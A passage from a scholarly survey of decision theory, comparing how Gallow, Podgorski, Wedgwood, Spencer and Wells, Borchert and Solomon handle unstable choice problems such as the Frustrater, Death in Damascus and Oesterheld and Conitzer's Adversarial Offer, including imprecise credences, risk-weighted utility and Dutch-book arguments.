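Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, makes the same comparison and gives a reason for it. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, Death is right about 90% of the people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10. Damascus looks better by 2 on the supposition that the man goes to Aleppo, and Aleppo looks better by 8 on the supposition that he goes to Damascus. So N(Aleppo, Damascus) = −2 + 8 = 6, and he should go to Aleppo.

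Causal decision theory tells the agent to reconsider once he has chosen a city, although he could have foreseen what he would learn from choosing. Like Harper, Gallow thinks the agent should use that information before he chooses, but only the part about how much his act improves on the alternatives. Gallow considers news that the world contains more money irrelevant, because the agent can't do anything about that.

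Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, also wants to keep the agent's credences about his own acts from determining what he should do. A man in Aleppo who knows that he is lazy expects to stay there, and so expects to find Death there. Causal decision theory therefore tells him to go to Damascus. Podgorski replies that the man's laziness is a poor reason to go, since he can make himself confident of either act by deciding on it.

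Podgorski also describes an asymmetric case in which the man's friends and family live in Aleppo. Living is worth 1,000 more than dying, and being in Aleppo adds 100 whether he lives or dies. Podgorski thinks the man should obviously stay there, but the deliberational theories leave him only 55% confident that he will. With a perfect predictor, staying is 900 worse than leaving on the supposition that he stays, and leaving is 1,100 worse than staying on the supposition that he leaves. Staying wins because its shortfall is smaller. Podgorski treats a choice among several options as a tournament of such pairwise contests, decided by the overall results.

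Pairwise contests can produce a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts money in one of three boxes. If she predicted P, she put $50 in R. If she predicted Q, she put $150 in P. If she predicted R, she put $100 in Q. Then

N(P, Q) = 115  
N(Q, R) = 80  
N(R, P) = 15

Barnett accepts that the agent should prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational and borrows a solution from the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman. The agent lists the preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, crossing out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here the agent crosses out the preference for R over P and so chooses P. When ties in strength affect which preference is crossed out, Gallow considers the different ways of ordering the tied preferences and permits any option that comes first on at least one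 suitable ordering.

This procedure has two attractive features. An option that wins all its contests always comes first, and adding a copy of an option, such as a second equally good road to Aleppo, never changes the ranking of the others. Copies can change the ranking for a causal theorist who starts out thinking that all his options are equally likely, since five roads to Aleppo would make him think he is probably going there.

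The procedure also gives no special status to ratifiable options. In Skyrms's shell game, only the shell with 10 cents is ratifiable, and the procedure ranks it last. It ranks the second shell first because an agent who picks the second misses out on $90 by not picking the third, while an agent who picks the third misses out on $180 by not picking the second. The agent therefore gets about $10, although Weirich thought that picking the third shell and getting $20 was plainly right.

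### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, designed a problem in which the safe option seems better than either gamble. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has distributed $100 between the boxes.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
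| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The agent can't usefully toss a coin, perhaps because the Frustrater detects people who randomize and punishes them severely. Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope.

An orthodox causal theorist never takes the envelope. The two boxes hold a total of $100 in every state, so their causal expected utilities add up to $100 whatever the agent's credences. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, and the envelope is worth only $40. The Adversarial Offer relies on the same kind of sum, and Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the resemblance. But the buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money, whereas the Frustrater's victim only fails to win any.

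Spencer and Wells give a more ordinary example with the same structure. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies. Since commuters think alike, the highway she picks will probably be the crowded one.

If the Frustrater's predictions are perfect, the newer rules favour the envelope. On Wedgwood's rule, the average payoff is $46.67 in every state, so each box scores −46.67 and the envelope −6.67. The envelope also beats both boxes in pairwise contests, because taking a box yields $40 less than the envelope would have, while taking the envelope yields only $10 less than either box would have.

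The pairwise result depends on the amounts. If the boxes held more than $160 in total, someone who took the envelope would miss out on more than $40, and Gallow's procedure would favour the boxes. Wedgwood's rule would still favour the envelope, because the average payoff would still be the same in every state.

The Semi-Frustrater, another case from Spencer and Wells, poses a harder problem for causal theorists. The agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and gets the contents of the matching box. The predictor puts $100 in the box she expects the agent not to choose and leaves the other empty. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses and 50% of the time about left-handed ones. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But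 a right-handed press pays $15 on average, and a left-handed one pays $50.

Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use his left hand, and that an option can therefore be rational even though another is better in every state. Gallow's procedure gives the same result. Pressing white with the left hand beats pressing black with the right by 70, and loses to pressing white with the right by only 10. The same holds if the colours are swapped, so the stronger preferences favour the left hand. Wedgwood excludes dominated options from the start, so he has to recommend the right hand.

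One might object that a causal theorist who accepts this should also take only one box in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers also end up richer. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers choose in rooms that contain more money. Left-handed and right-handed people choose in rooms that contain the same amount, so the difference in their winnings must come from how they choose.

The reply needs some adjustment for the Adversarial Offer, where decliners usually face $6 in the boxes and buyers face $3. A decliner takes none of that money and would keep the same dollar if the boxes were empty, so the larger sum can't explain why he does better than the buyer.

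Spencer and Wells think orthodox theory fails in these cases because a quantity such as causal expected utility can guide a choice only if the agent can know both which option he will choose and that this option maximizes the quantity. He can know both about taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but not about any option in the Frustrater, because once he knows which option he will choose, another looks better. They therefore require an agent to maximize causal expected utility only if an option that does so is also ratifiable, so the requirement doesn't apply to the buyer in the seller's case. Some of the envelope's appeal may come from risk aversion or imprecise credences, which are separate reasons for declining.

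### Applying the rules to the seller's offer

In the Adversarial Offer, the benchmark on Wedgwood's rule is $0.33 if the seller predicted a purchase and $1.33 if she predicted that the buyer would decline. With the usual assumptions about her errors,

W(B1) = 0.75 × (−1 − 0.33) + 0.25 × (2 − 0.33) = −0.58  
W(decline) = 0.75 × (0 − 1.33) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.33) = −1.08

so he should buy a box. The pairwise theories agree. On the supposition that he buys B1, it is worth $0.25 less than declining. On the supposition that he declines, declining is worth $1.625 less than B1. So N(B1, decline) = −0.25 + 1.625 = 1.375. The boxes tie with each other, and declining loses both its contests. If Podgorski's tournament scores its contests in this way, declining can't win there either.

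Whichever option the agent supposes he takes, he ranks the options in the same order here as in the Frustrater. If he supposes that he takes one box, he ranks the other box first, the safe option second and the box he took last. If he supposes that he takes the safe option, he prefers either box. The verdicts differ only because of the amounts. In the Frustrater, taking the envelope is evidence that each box holds $50, only $10 more than the envelope. Here, declining the seller's offer is evidence that both boxes are full and that the buyer is passing up a large profit.

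The Frustrater only moves a fixed sum between the boxes, while the seller adds money when she predicts that the buyer will decline. If she split a single $3 prize when she predicted this, leaving $1.50 in each box, Wedgwood's benchmark would be $0.33 in every state, and a buyer who followed his theory would decline. On the pairwise theories the buyer would still buy, because declining would look $0.50 worse than a box, while a box would look only $0.25 worse than declining. On those theories he would decline only if the seller were right more than five sixths of the time.

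The first of two other measures of instability scores an option by its shortfall against the best alternative, supposing the agent chooses that option. The shortfall is $1.50 for buying a box and $1.625 for declining, so the buyer should buy, though by a narrow margin. He should decline if the seller is right more than about 78% of the time. He should also decline at 75% accuracy if the seller's mistakes about buyers always consist in predicting that they will decline, because the box they leave behind is then certain to be full.

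Wedgwood mentions but rejects the other measure, which sets the benchmark at the best payoff available in each state, so that the agent minimizes his expected regret. In the original offer the best payoff is always $2. A buyer gets an empty box 75% of the time and then falls $3 short, so his expected regret is $2.25. Someone who declines always falls $2 short, so the agent should decline. This result doesn't depend on how the seller's errors are distributed, and it holds at any accuracy high enough for her to make a profit. The same rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater.

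Many causal theorists want this combination. Wedgwood objects that the rule ignores how much better the best option is than its rivals. If one act would turn out to be slightly better than the alternative and another far better, both have zero regret and the rule treats them as equally good.

The seller can also defeat this rule by putting $4 in each box when she predicts that the buyer will decline. His expected regret from declining rises to 0.75 × $3 + 0.25 × $2 = $2.75, while his expected regret from buying stays at $2.25, so he buys. The change costs her nothing under the assumed pattern of errors, because she never makes that prediction about someone who buys.

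| Amount in each box if she predicted he would decline | $1.50 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood, average payoff as benchmark | Decline | Buy | Buy |
| Barnett and Gallow | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Smallest shortfall against the best rival | Decline | Buy | Buy |
| Least expected regret | Decline | Decline | Buy |

Each of these rules treats declining as worse than buying an empty box when there is evidence of a large enough missed profit. Evidential theorists and people who follow Weirich's rule decline in all three versions.

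The pairwise theories can lose money where a causal theorist would not. Suppose the seller is right 75% of the time but lowers the prize to $1.90. A causal theorist who is sure the seller didn't predict a refusal, and who thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted B1 or B2, values buying either box at −$0.05 and declines. But N(B1, decline) is still positive, at about 0.14, so Barnett and Gallow must advise buying, at an average loss of about $0.53.

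Wedgwood's theory gives the buyer some ways to avoid buying, though they are awkward. If he is virtually certain that he will never buy from such a seller, the theory excludes both boxes and lets him decline, but this makes the verdict depend on his confidence about his own choice. The more permissive version allows him to decline regardless of what he expects to do, because each option ranks first when its own payoff is the benchmark. For the same reason, it also permits him to buy either box.

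Adding terrible options would also help the agent. If he had seven ways to throw away a dollar and the theory counted them all, the average benchmark would vary so little between states that declining would rank highest. Wedgwood excludes these options because declining dominates them.

Gallow could defend buying by saying that an agent should care about the difference his act makes. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents a debate in which a causal theorist concludes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not merely having it. Compared with the alternatives in the same room, a buyer would have done slightly better by declining, while a decliner would have done much better by buying.

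The profit a decliner misses is available only to a buyer whom the seller wrongly expected to decline. Raising it from $2 to $3 per box doesn't improve his chance of getting it, since the seller will usually foresee a purchase. It is hard to see why the increase should make him more willing to pay his dollar.

### Combining the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem

Borchert and Spencer raise the same objection with a Doubled Frustrater, in which the boxes hold $200 in all and the envelope still holds $40. The predictor is just as good at leaving the agent with an empty box, so they think anyone who took the envelope in the original case should take it here too. On Gallow's theory, the agent should switch to a box, because taking the envelope here means missing out on $60.

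They add a version in which the agent can either take a $40 envelope at once or enter a room and face the Doubled Frustrater with the same envelope still available. Entering shouldn't be worse than taking the envelope at once, since he can still take it inside. But if he expects to take a box once inside, Gallow's comparison can favour staying out.

Their main case adds a fourth option, paying $20 for the envelope. A second predictor put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box if she predicted that the agent would pay. If both predictors are perfect, the payoffs are as follows.

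| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: takes envelope | Predicted: pays for envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Borchert and Spencer argue that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the envelope here without paying. Paying $20 for something he could have for free is like leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, and the boxes are as frustrating here as they are in the Frustrater.

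Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since people who pay get $60 and people who take the envelope get $40. Causal decision theory always favours a box, because at least one box is worth $60 more than the envelope whatever the agent's credences are.

If an agent combines the two theories by maximizing a weighted average of evidential and causal value, no weighting makes the envelope the best option. If evidential value has more than half the weight, paying beats taking the envelope, because paying has $20 more evidential value and $20 less causal value. If evidential value has half the weight or less, one of the boxes beats the envelope, because that box has $40 less evidential value and at least $60 more causal value.

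Gallow's theory recommends a box, which beats the envelope by 20 and paying by 60. Spencer published another theory in 2021, on which the agent first calculates causal expected utility over the fullest descriptions of the past. An option is stably best if it is best both on his present credences and on the supposition that he chooses it. If no option is stably best, he leaves out the most recent part of the past and recalculates, repeating this until one is. The last possible stage uses evidential value. On this theory he takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Doubled Frustrater. The Adversarial Offer has the same structure as the Doubled Frustrater, so he should presumably decline the offer.

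In the combined problem, though, he pays the $20. If instead one predictor fills only the envelope and the other fills only the boxes, he takes the envelope for free, even though the causal and evidential values haven't changed.

Borchert and Spencer don't discuss Wedgwood's rule, but it passes their test. Taking the envelope dominates paying for it, so Wedgwood would exclude paying. The remaining payoffs then average $80 in each of the first three states, and the fourth state has no probability unless the agent pays. A box scores −80 and the envelope −40, so the agent takes the envelope. This works because the boxes again hold the same total in each of those three states. The buyer in the seller case still loses money by following the rule.

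### Knowing which option is best

The pairwise comparison can also forbid an agent from taking an option he knows to be best. Suppose the nice demon offers prizes of 1 and 2 and predicts perfectly. The first act beats the second by 1 if the agent supposes he will take the first, and the second beats the first by 2 if he supposes he will take the second. The comparison therefore requires him to choose the second. But if he knows he will choose the first, he also knows that the demon predicted this and that the second act would pay nothing.

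Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, rejects theories based on graded ratifiability for this reason, holding that agents may always choose an option they know to be best. In a reply, *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow agrees that defenders of these theories must give up that principle, but denies that orthodox causal theorists can keep it.

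Gallow gives up a second principle in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. The sure-thing principle holds that if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that some claim was true or that it was false, you should prefer it now. Gallow argues that no plausible theory can satisfy this principle and also give advice that stays the same while the agent makes up his mind. In the Semi-Frustrater, for example, if the agent learned which box held the $100, he would prefer using his right hand to using his left for either button, whichever box it was. Before he learns this, Gallow advises him to use his left. Causal theorists have long used reasoning similar to the sure-thing principle to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

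## Causal decision theorists who decline: imprecise credences and risk aversion

The proof that a causal decision theorist buys a box assumes that he has one exact credence in each state and values a gamble at its expected payoff. If either assumption is false, he may be able to decline the offer, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Credences that cover a range

Suppose an urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that someone who knows only this has no good reason to settle on a credence of 0.35 in yellow. A set of probability functions, one for each possible mix, represents this person's beliefs better, with probabilities for yellow ranging from 0 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014)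 compares such a set to a committee in which each member has exact credences.

An option then has a range of expected utilities. One well-known rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, show that an agent would follow this rule at equilibrium in a game against a bookie who picks a probability function from the set.

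The buyer knows how likely each box is to be full given what he does. Suppose he has no view about what he will do, so that his set includes every combination of credences about his own acts. Under each member of the set, a box's value is a weighted average of the figures in its row of the table of suppositions, so its lowest value is the lowest figure in that row.

| | Lowest expected value | Supposition that gives it |
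|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | He buys B1 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | He buys B2 |
| Decline | $0 | Any |

So he declines. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the lowest expected value is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so he takes both.

The set doesn't have to be this wide. Buying a $1 box that may hold $3 has a negative expected value whenever the chance that it is full is below one third. The buyer declines if, for each box, at least one member of the set gives a chance below one third. The members must be different for the two boxes, since the two chances always add up to at least 1.

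With the wide set, the buyer doesn't lose money on average from any single offer that he can decline for free. He takes an option A only if its lowest value is at least $0. That value can't be higher than U(A | A), which is the average result an informed onlooker expects from A, so this average is also at least $0.

The rule also passes the test that Borchert and Spencer built by combining Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater. If the predictors are perfect, the lowest value is $0 for each box, $40 for the envelope and $20 for paying for the envelope, so the agent takes the envelope without paying. But because the rule never recommends a dominated option, it still favours the right hand in the Semi-Frustrater, where agents who use their left hand win more.

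### Complementary bets

A bet that costs 35 cents and pays $1 if the marble is yellow has a complement, which costs 65 cents and pays $1 if it isn't. Whatever one bet gains, the other loses, so if the first has an expected value of 5 cents on some probability function, the second has an expected value of −5 cents. An agent with exact credences must therefore favour one bet, unless both have an expected value of zero. An agent whose credence in yellow ranges from 0 to 0.7 can refuse both, since the first bet has a negative expected value at probabilities below 0.35 and the second has one at probabilities above it.

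Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller's boxes are roughly complementary, because whenever one is empty the other is full. They would be exactly complementary if each cost $1.50 and it were certain that the seller had predicted a purchase. They cost only $1 each, so a buyer with exact credences always wants one of them.

Bradley thinks it is unreasonable to require an agent to take one side of every bet. Someone may refuse to bet on yellow because he has little evidence either way, without being confident that the marble isn't yellow. Suppose he won't pay even 10 cents for a $1 bet on yellow or on blue, and we force him to take the other side. He then pays 90 cents to bet against yellow and 90 cents to bet against blue. He is also happy to pay 60 cents for a bet against red, which has a 70% chance of winning. The three bets cost $2.40 and exactly two of them pay $1 each, so he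 is sure to lose 40 cents. This is a different kind of loss from the buyer's, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, but the agent escapes it in the same way, by refusing both sides.

### What the buyer's evidence supports

To justify adopting a range of credences, the buyer needs a reason to think that his evidence supports no exact figure, not just the prospect of saving money. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, offers such a reason, using an example from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. A box contains coloured balls, exactly three of them blue, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the chance that it has a red spot is one third. But you have no idea how likely you are to draw a ball with a red spot, because you don't know what the other balls look like. Borchert thinks that a predictor's track record is similar. The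 buyer can learn from it that B1 is 25% likely to be full if he takes it, without learning how likely B1 is to be full overall.

If so, the buyer can't calculate causal expected utilities, and the theory gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem. Borchert recovers the usual answer, taking both boxes, by adding the principle that an option is irrational if some other option has a higher causal expected utility on every coherent credence function. This principle doesn't rule out declining the seller's offer, because neither box beats declining on every credence function, although on each function at least one of them does.

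One might think this is enough to make declining irrational. Borchert answers with a choice among three options whose payoffs depend on which of two states holds:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 |
| B | $11 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $11 |

In each state another option does better than A, but A is the sensible choice unless the agent is more than about 91% confident of one state. Borchert's main target is the Frustrater, but he thinks the argument also applies to the Adversarial Offer.

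The buyer still needs a decision rule, and not every rule for sets of credences leads him to decline. Isaac Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best according to at least one member of the set. Declining is not best according to any member, so he would have to buy. The rule of minimizing the largest expected regret favours the envelope in the Frustrater, but with the wide set it favours buying, by the same narrow margin as the rule that compares each option's shortfall.

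A buyer who follows the worst-case rule can work out that he will decline. If he uses this information, every credence function in his set will assign a high probability to both boxes being full, so declining is no more ratifiable for him than for anyone else. He can keep his range of credences only if he deliberates without considering what he expects to choose.

Borchert argues that the agent should leave his credences about what he will choose out of his deliberation, because it is a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" or "I shouldn't". Joyce agrees that this is a fallacy but denies that the agent commits it, since the agent's reason for choosing a box is his credence about where the money is. Borchert replies that this only adds a step, because the agent has that credence only as a result of what he expects to do. Borchert doesn't consider his reply decisive.

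A seller with many customers might also supply the missing evidence. Suppose her records show that she fills B1 and B2 equally often for people who buy, and the buyer has no reason to think he is unusual. He can then give each box a credence of one half without first predicting his own choice. He would then buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. Borchert challenges critics to find a case in which exact credences are justified and stable and the safe option is still clearly right. This may be such a case, provided the buyer doesn't change his credences as he starts to lean towards a box.

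### Refused gains and changes over time

The worst-case rule can also make an agent turn down good bets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who takes both is sure to gain $5. If his credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value of bet A is −$5 and that of bet B is −$7.50, so he refuses both when he judges each bet by itself. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact credences.

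An agent who looks ahead can avoid this mistake. Once he has taken bet A, adding bet B turns a gamble whose lowest value is −$5 into a certain gain of $5, so he would add it. He knows this beforehand, so he takes bet A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short. And Elga restricts the argument to claims that the agent considers independent of whether he bets, which excludes claims about what is in the seller's boxes.

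Looking ahead doesn't help when the agent can take only one of the bets. Suppose a stranger who can't predict anyone puts $3 in one of two boxes, by a method the agent knows nothing about, and offers to sell him one box for $1. If his credence that B1 is full ranges from 0 to 1, he would refuse both boxes at any price. Letting an unpredictable coin choose the box would solve this problem, because the toss has an expected value of $0.50 on every credence in the set. Unlike an ordinary causal theorist, he would then strictly prefer tossing the coin to buying either box outright.

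A more serious difficulty is that learning something can widen the range. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The tosses might always match, for example, or never match. The buyer is 50% confident that the second toss will land heads. Once he sees the first toss, his credence ranges from 0 to 1, whichever way it landed. (Grünwald and Halpern, who take the example from Peter Walley, assign the wide range to the time before the first toss, apparently by mistake.)

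A bookmaker could make money from this without predicting anything about the buyer. She charges him $1 for a ticket that pays $3 if the second toss lands heads, which he values at $1.50. Then she shows him the first toss. His lowest valuation of the ticket is now $0, so he will sell it back for a cent, and he is certain to lose 99 cents. If he foresees this, he can refuse the ticket or pay her not to show him the toss.

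Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals as the result of playing against two different bookies, one who must choose a probability function before the first toss and one who can choose afterwards. They prove that the conflict disappears if the set is rectangular, which roughly means that any of its credences about the first toss can be combined with any of its credences about what would follow each result. In this example, the buyer's credence in heads on the second toss would then already range from 0 to 1 at the start. He would never buy the ticket, so he would avoid the sure loss by giving up a good bet.

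In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder discusses the opposite problem, in which evidence fails to narrow the range of credences. If the buyer's set includes, for every possible pattern in the stranger's choices, someone who is almost certain of it, the set may still have nearly the full range after he has watched the stranger fill a thousand boxes, because some members will attribute the whole record to luck. To avoid this, he would need to exclude the most stubborn members from the start, but then his set would reflect more than his evidence.

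### Weighing the risk

The buyer can instead keep exact credences and refuse because he dislikes risk. This dislike has to go beyond the ordinary caution of someone for whom losing $100,000 would hurt more than winning it would help, since utilities already reflect that. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows an agent to be cautious about utility itself.

List the possible utilities of an option A from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. Its risk-weighted value is

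R(A) = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(probability of getting at least uⱼ)

where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. The agent is sure of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 100 × 0.25 = 25.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) illustrates the theory with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain gain of 1 to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of 2 to an 11% chance of 1. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences maximize expected utility. The theory allows both if r(p) = p², since the first gamble is then worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, just below 1, while the 10% chance of 2 is worth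 0.02 and the 11% chance of 1 is worth 0.0121.

Solomon thinks the same caution explains why people want the envelope in the Frustrater. Suppose an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Each box is then worth $31.25 to her, and the envelope is worth $40. If she deliberates to equilibrium and the predictor is 90% accurate, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Solomon therefore gives causal theorists two replies, without choosing between them. Those who accept risk aversion can recommend the envelope, and those who think risk aversion irrational can dismiss the preference for the envelope as they dismiss Allais's preferences.

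The second reply is less convincing when applied to the seller's boxes. The buyer in the original offer is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral onlooker still expects him to lose money. Solomon would answer that causal theorists already reject the onlooker's reasoning, but in that case the risk-neutral buyer should still buy.

### How risk-averse the buyer has to be

Buying a box leaves the buyer with −$1 at worst and $2 at best, so its risk-weighted value is

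R(B1) = −1 + 3 × r(P(B1 full))

At the deliberational equilibrium for a risk-neutral buyer, each box has a probability of one half of being full. A risk-averse buyer with the same credences prefers to decline if r(1/2) is below one third, which means he would pay less than $33.33 for an even chance at $100. If r(p) = pᵏ, he declines when k is above about 1.58. With k = 2, for example, buying either box is worth −$0.25 to him.

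However, these credences are no longer in equilibrium. As the buyer becomes more confident that he will decline, he becomes more confident that both boxes are full. Let d be his credence that he will decline, with the rest divided evenly between the boxes. On the usual convention about the seller's errors, each box is full with probability 0.5 + 0.375d. With k = 2, a box is worth $0 when this probability is about 0.577, so d is only about 0.21.

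| k | Value of an even chance at $100 | Value of a box at even credences | Credence in declining at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $0.50 | 0% |
| 1.58 | about $33 | about $0 | 0% |
| 2 | $25.00 | −$0.25 | 21% |
| 4 | $6.25 | −$0.81 | 69% |
| 8.23 | $0.33 | −$0.99 | 100% |

The buyer is certain that he will decline only if he is so cautious that he would pay no more than about 33 cents for an even chance at $100. With k = 2, he is 79% confident that he will buy, and if he acts with the probabilities he assigns to his options, he loses about $0.20 on average. With the same k, the agent in the Frustrater was 85% confident of taking the safe option. As with the pairwise theories, the results differ because declining the seller's offer is evidence that both boxes are full.

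Solomon suggests two ways to interpret equilibrium credences. They may be the probabilities with which the agent acts, or they may only describe her expectations, leaving her free to pick any option that still has positive credence. On the second interpretation, the buyer with k = 2 may either decline or buy.

This degree of caution also leads to refusing favorable bets elsewhere. Suppose an honest stranger offers a bet that costs $1 and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The buyer with k = 2 refuses. The buyer with imprecise credences accepts, because he knows the chance of heads, and so the bet has a net expected value of $0.50 on every credence function in his set.

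### Raising the prize

The seller can't profit on average by putting more money in the boxes to tempt a worst-case buyer with the wide set. With accuracy r, she profits on average when the prize of M dollars is below 1/(1 − r). The buyer values each box at M(1 − r) − 1 at worst, so he buys only when M is above 1/(1 − r). At 75% accuracy, both limits are $4, and any prize large enough to tempt him loses her money on average. Increasing only the prize she offers when she predicts a refusal doesn't help her either. That change defeated the rule of least expected regret, but under the assumed pattern of errors it leaves the lowest value of each box at −$0.25.

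He can be exploited if his set of credences is narrower. Suppose his credence that each box is full ranges only from 0.3 to 0.7. If a full box contains $3, he declines, because the lowest expected value of buying a box is −$0.10. If it contains $3.50, the lowest expected value is $0.05, so he buys a box and loses about $0.13 on average.

The risk-averse buyer has a similar weakness, because his attitude to risk doesn't depend on how accurate the seller is. With k = 2, he values a box at M/4 − 1 when his credences are even, so he buys if the prize is above $4. A seller who is right 90% of the time can offer a $6 prize. The buyer then values each box at $0.50 but loses $0.40 on average, the same amount as a risk-neutral causal theorist would.

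## Binding oneself before or after the prediction

The cautious buyers decided with the boxes in front of them. A buyer could also bind himself irrevocably to a choice before the boxes arrive. The effect depends on whether he does this before or after the seller makes her prediction. Suppose she predicts on Sunday and sells on Tuesday.

On Saturday, a commitment can still affect what the predictor will put in the boxes, so the buyer would bind himself to decline. He would pay up to $0.25 to do this, which is his expected loss if he leaves Tuesday's choice open.

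By Monday, each box is already full or empty. Binding himself to buy B1 is worth 3 × P(B1 full) − 1 dollars, the same as buying it on Tuesday. As before, at least one purchase must be worth $0.50 or more. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted each purchase, his options compare as follows.

| | Value on Saturday | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Tuesday's choice open | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
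| Bind himself to decline | $0 | $0 |
| Bind himself to buy B1 | −$0.25 | $0.50 |

Even on Monday, the agent values leaving the choice open at −$0.25, because Tuesday's purchase is not yet one of his options. Joyce explains, in a passage Ahmed quotes in *Frustration and Delay*, that causal decision theory assesses future acts "using their current news values". News that he will buy a box is bad because the box will probably be empty.

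So on Monday he would pay up to $0.75 for someone to hold him to a purchase that he will be free to make the next day. If he paid $0.50 for this, and the seller's record also holds for buyers who are bound, his average loss would rise to $0.75.

### Paying to cancel the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the gap between present and future choices to construct a sure loss. In their Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller again makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. If he doesn't pay, she offers him the two boxes on Tuesday on the usual terms. The buyer knows the rules throughout. The seller doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

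The buyer reasons backwards from Tuesday, when he will follow causal decision theory and buy a box, although he may not yet know which one. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 if he refuses Monday's offer and $0.20 if he accepts it, so he pays. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

The mistake seems to be Tuesday's choice. An evidential theorist who knew that he would become a causal theorist overnight would also pay on Monday. The seller would prefer that he did not pay on Monday, since she expects to make $0.25 from Tuesday's sale.

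One might object that this isn't a proper Dutch book because the seller knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

They put the extra choice before the sale because offering one afterwards might not work. The buyer would gladly pay a small fee to undo his purchase, but if he foresaw this, he might not buy in the first place. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a short post since replaced by a revised argument, avoids this problem in Death in Damascus. As the man chooses a city, he can make a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. With even credences, he expects a net gain of 0.5. Once he has chosen, someone offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts because he now expects to die. The two bets together lose him 0.5 whatever happens.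 He makes the first bet even if he foresees the second, because the second offer comes whether or not he makes the first.

### Why ratifiability doesn't help

Paying on Monday passes the ratifiability test. The payment is no evidence about how well the seller has foreseen what the buyer would take on Tuesday, so the figures are the same whichever option he supposes he chooses:

U(pay | pay) = −$0.20, U(refuse | pay) = −$0.25  
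U(refuse | refuse) = −$0.25, U(pay | refuse) = −$0.20

Paying is therefore the only ratifiable option. Deliberating to equilibrium gives the same result, since neither option's value changes as he grows more confident that he will pay. The earlier proof that a ratifiable option never loses money on average depends on the agent being able to decline for free. Here refusing costs him $0.25 on average, because of what he will do next.

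A strict ratificationist without a coin has no permissible option on Tuesday, so he can't infer from his theory that he will buy. If he thinks he will buy with probability b, refusing to pay on Monday costs him an average of 0.25b dollars, and he should pay if b is above 80%.

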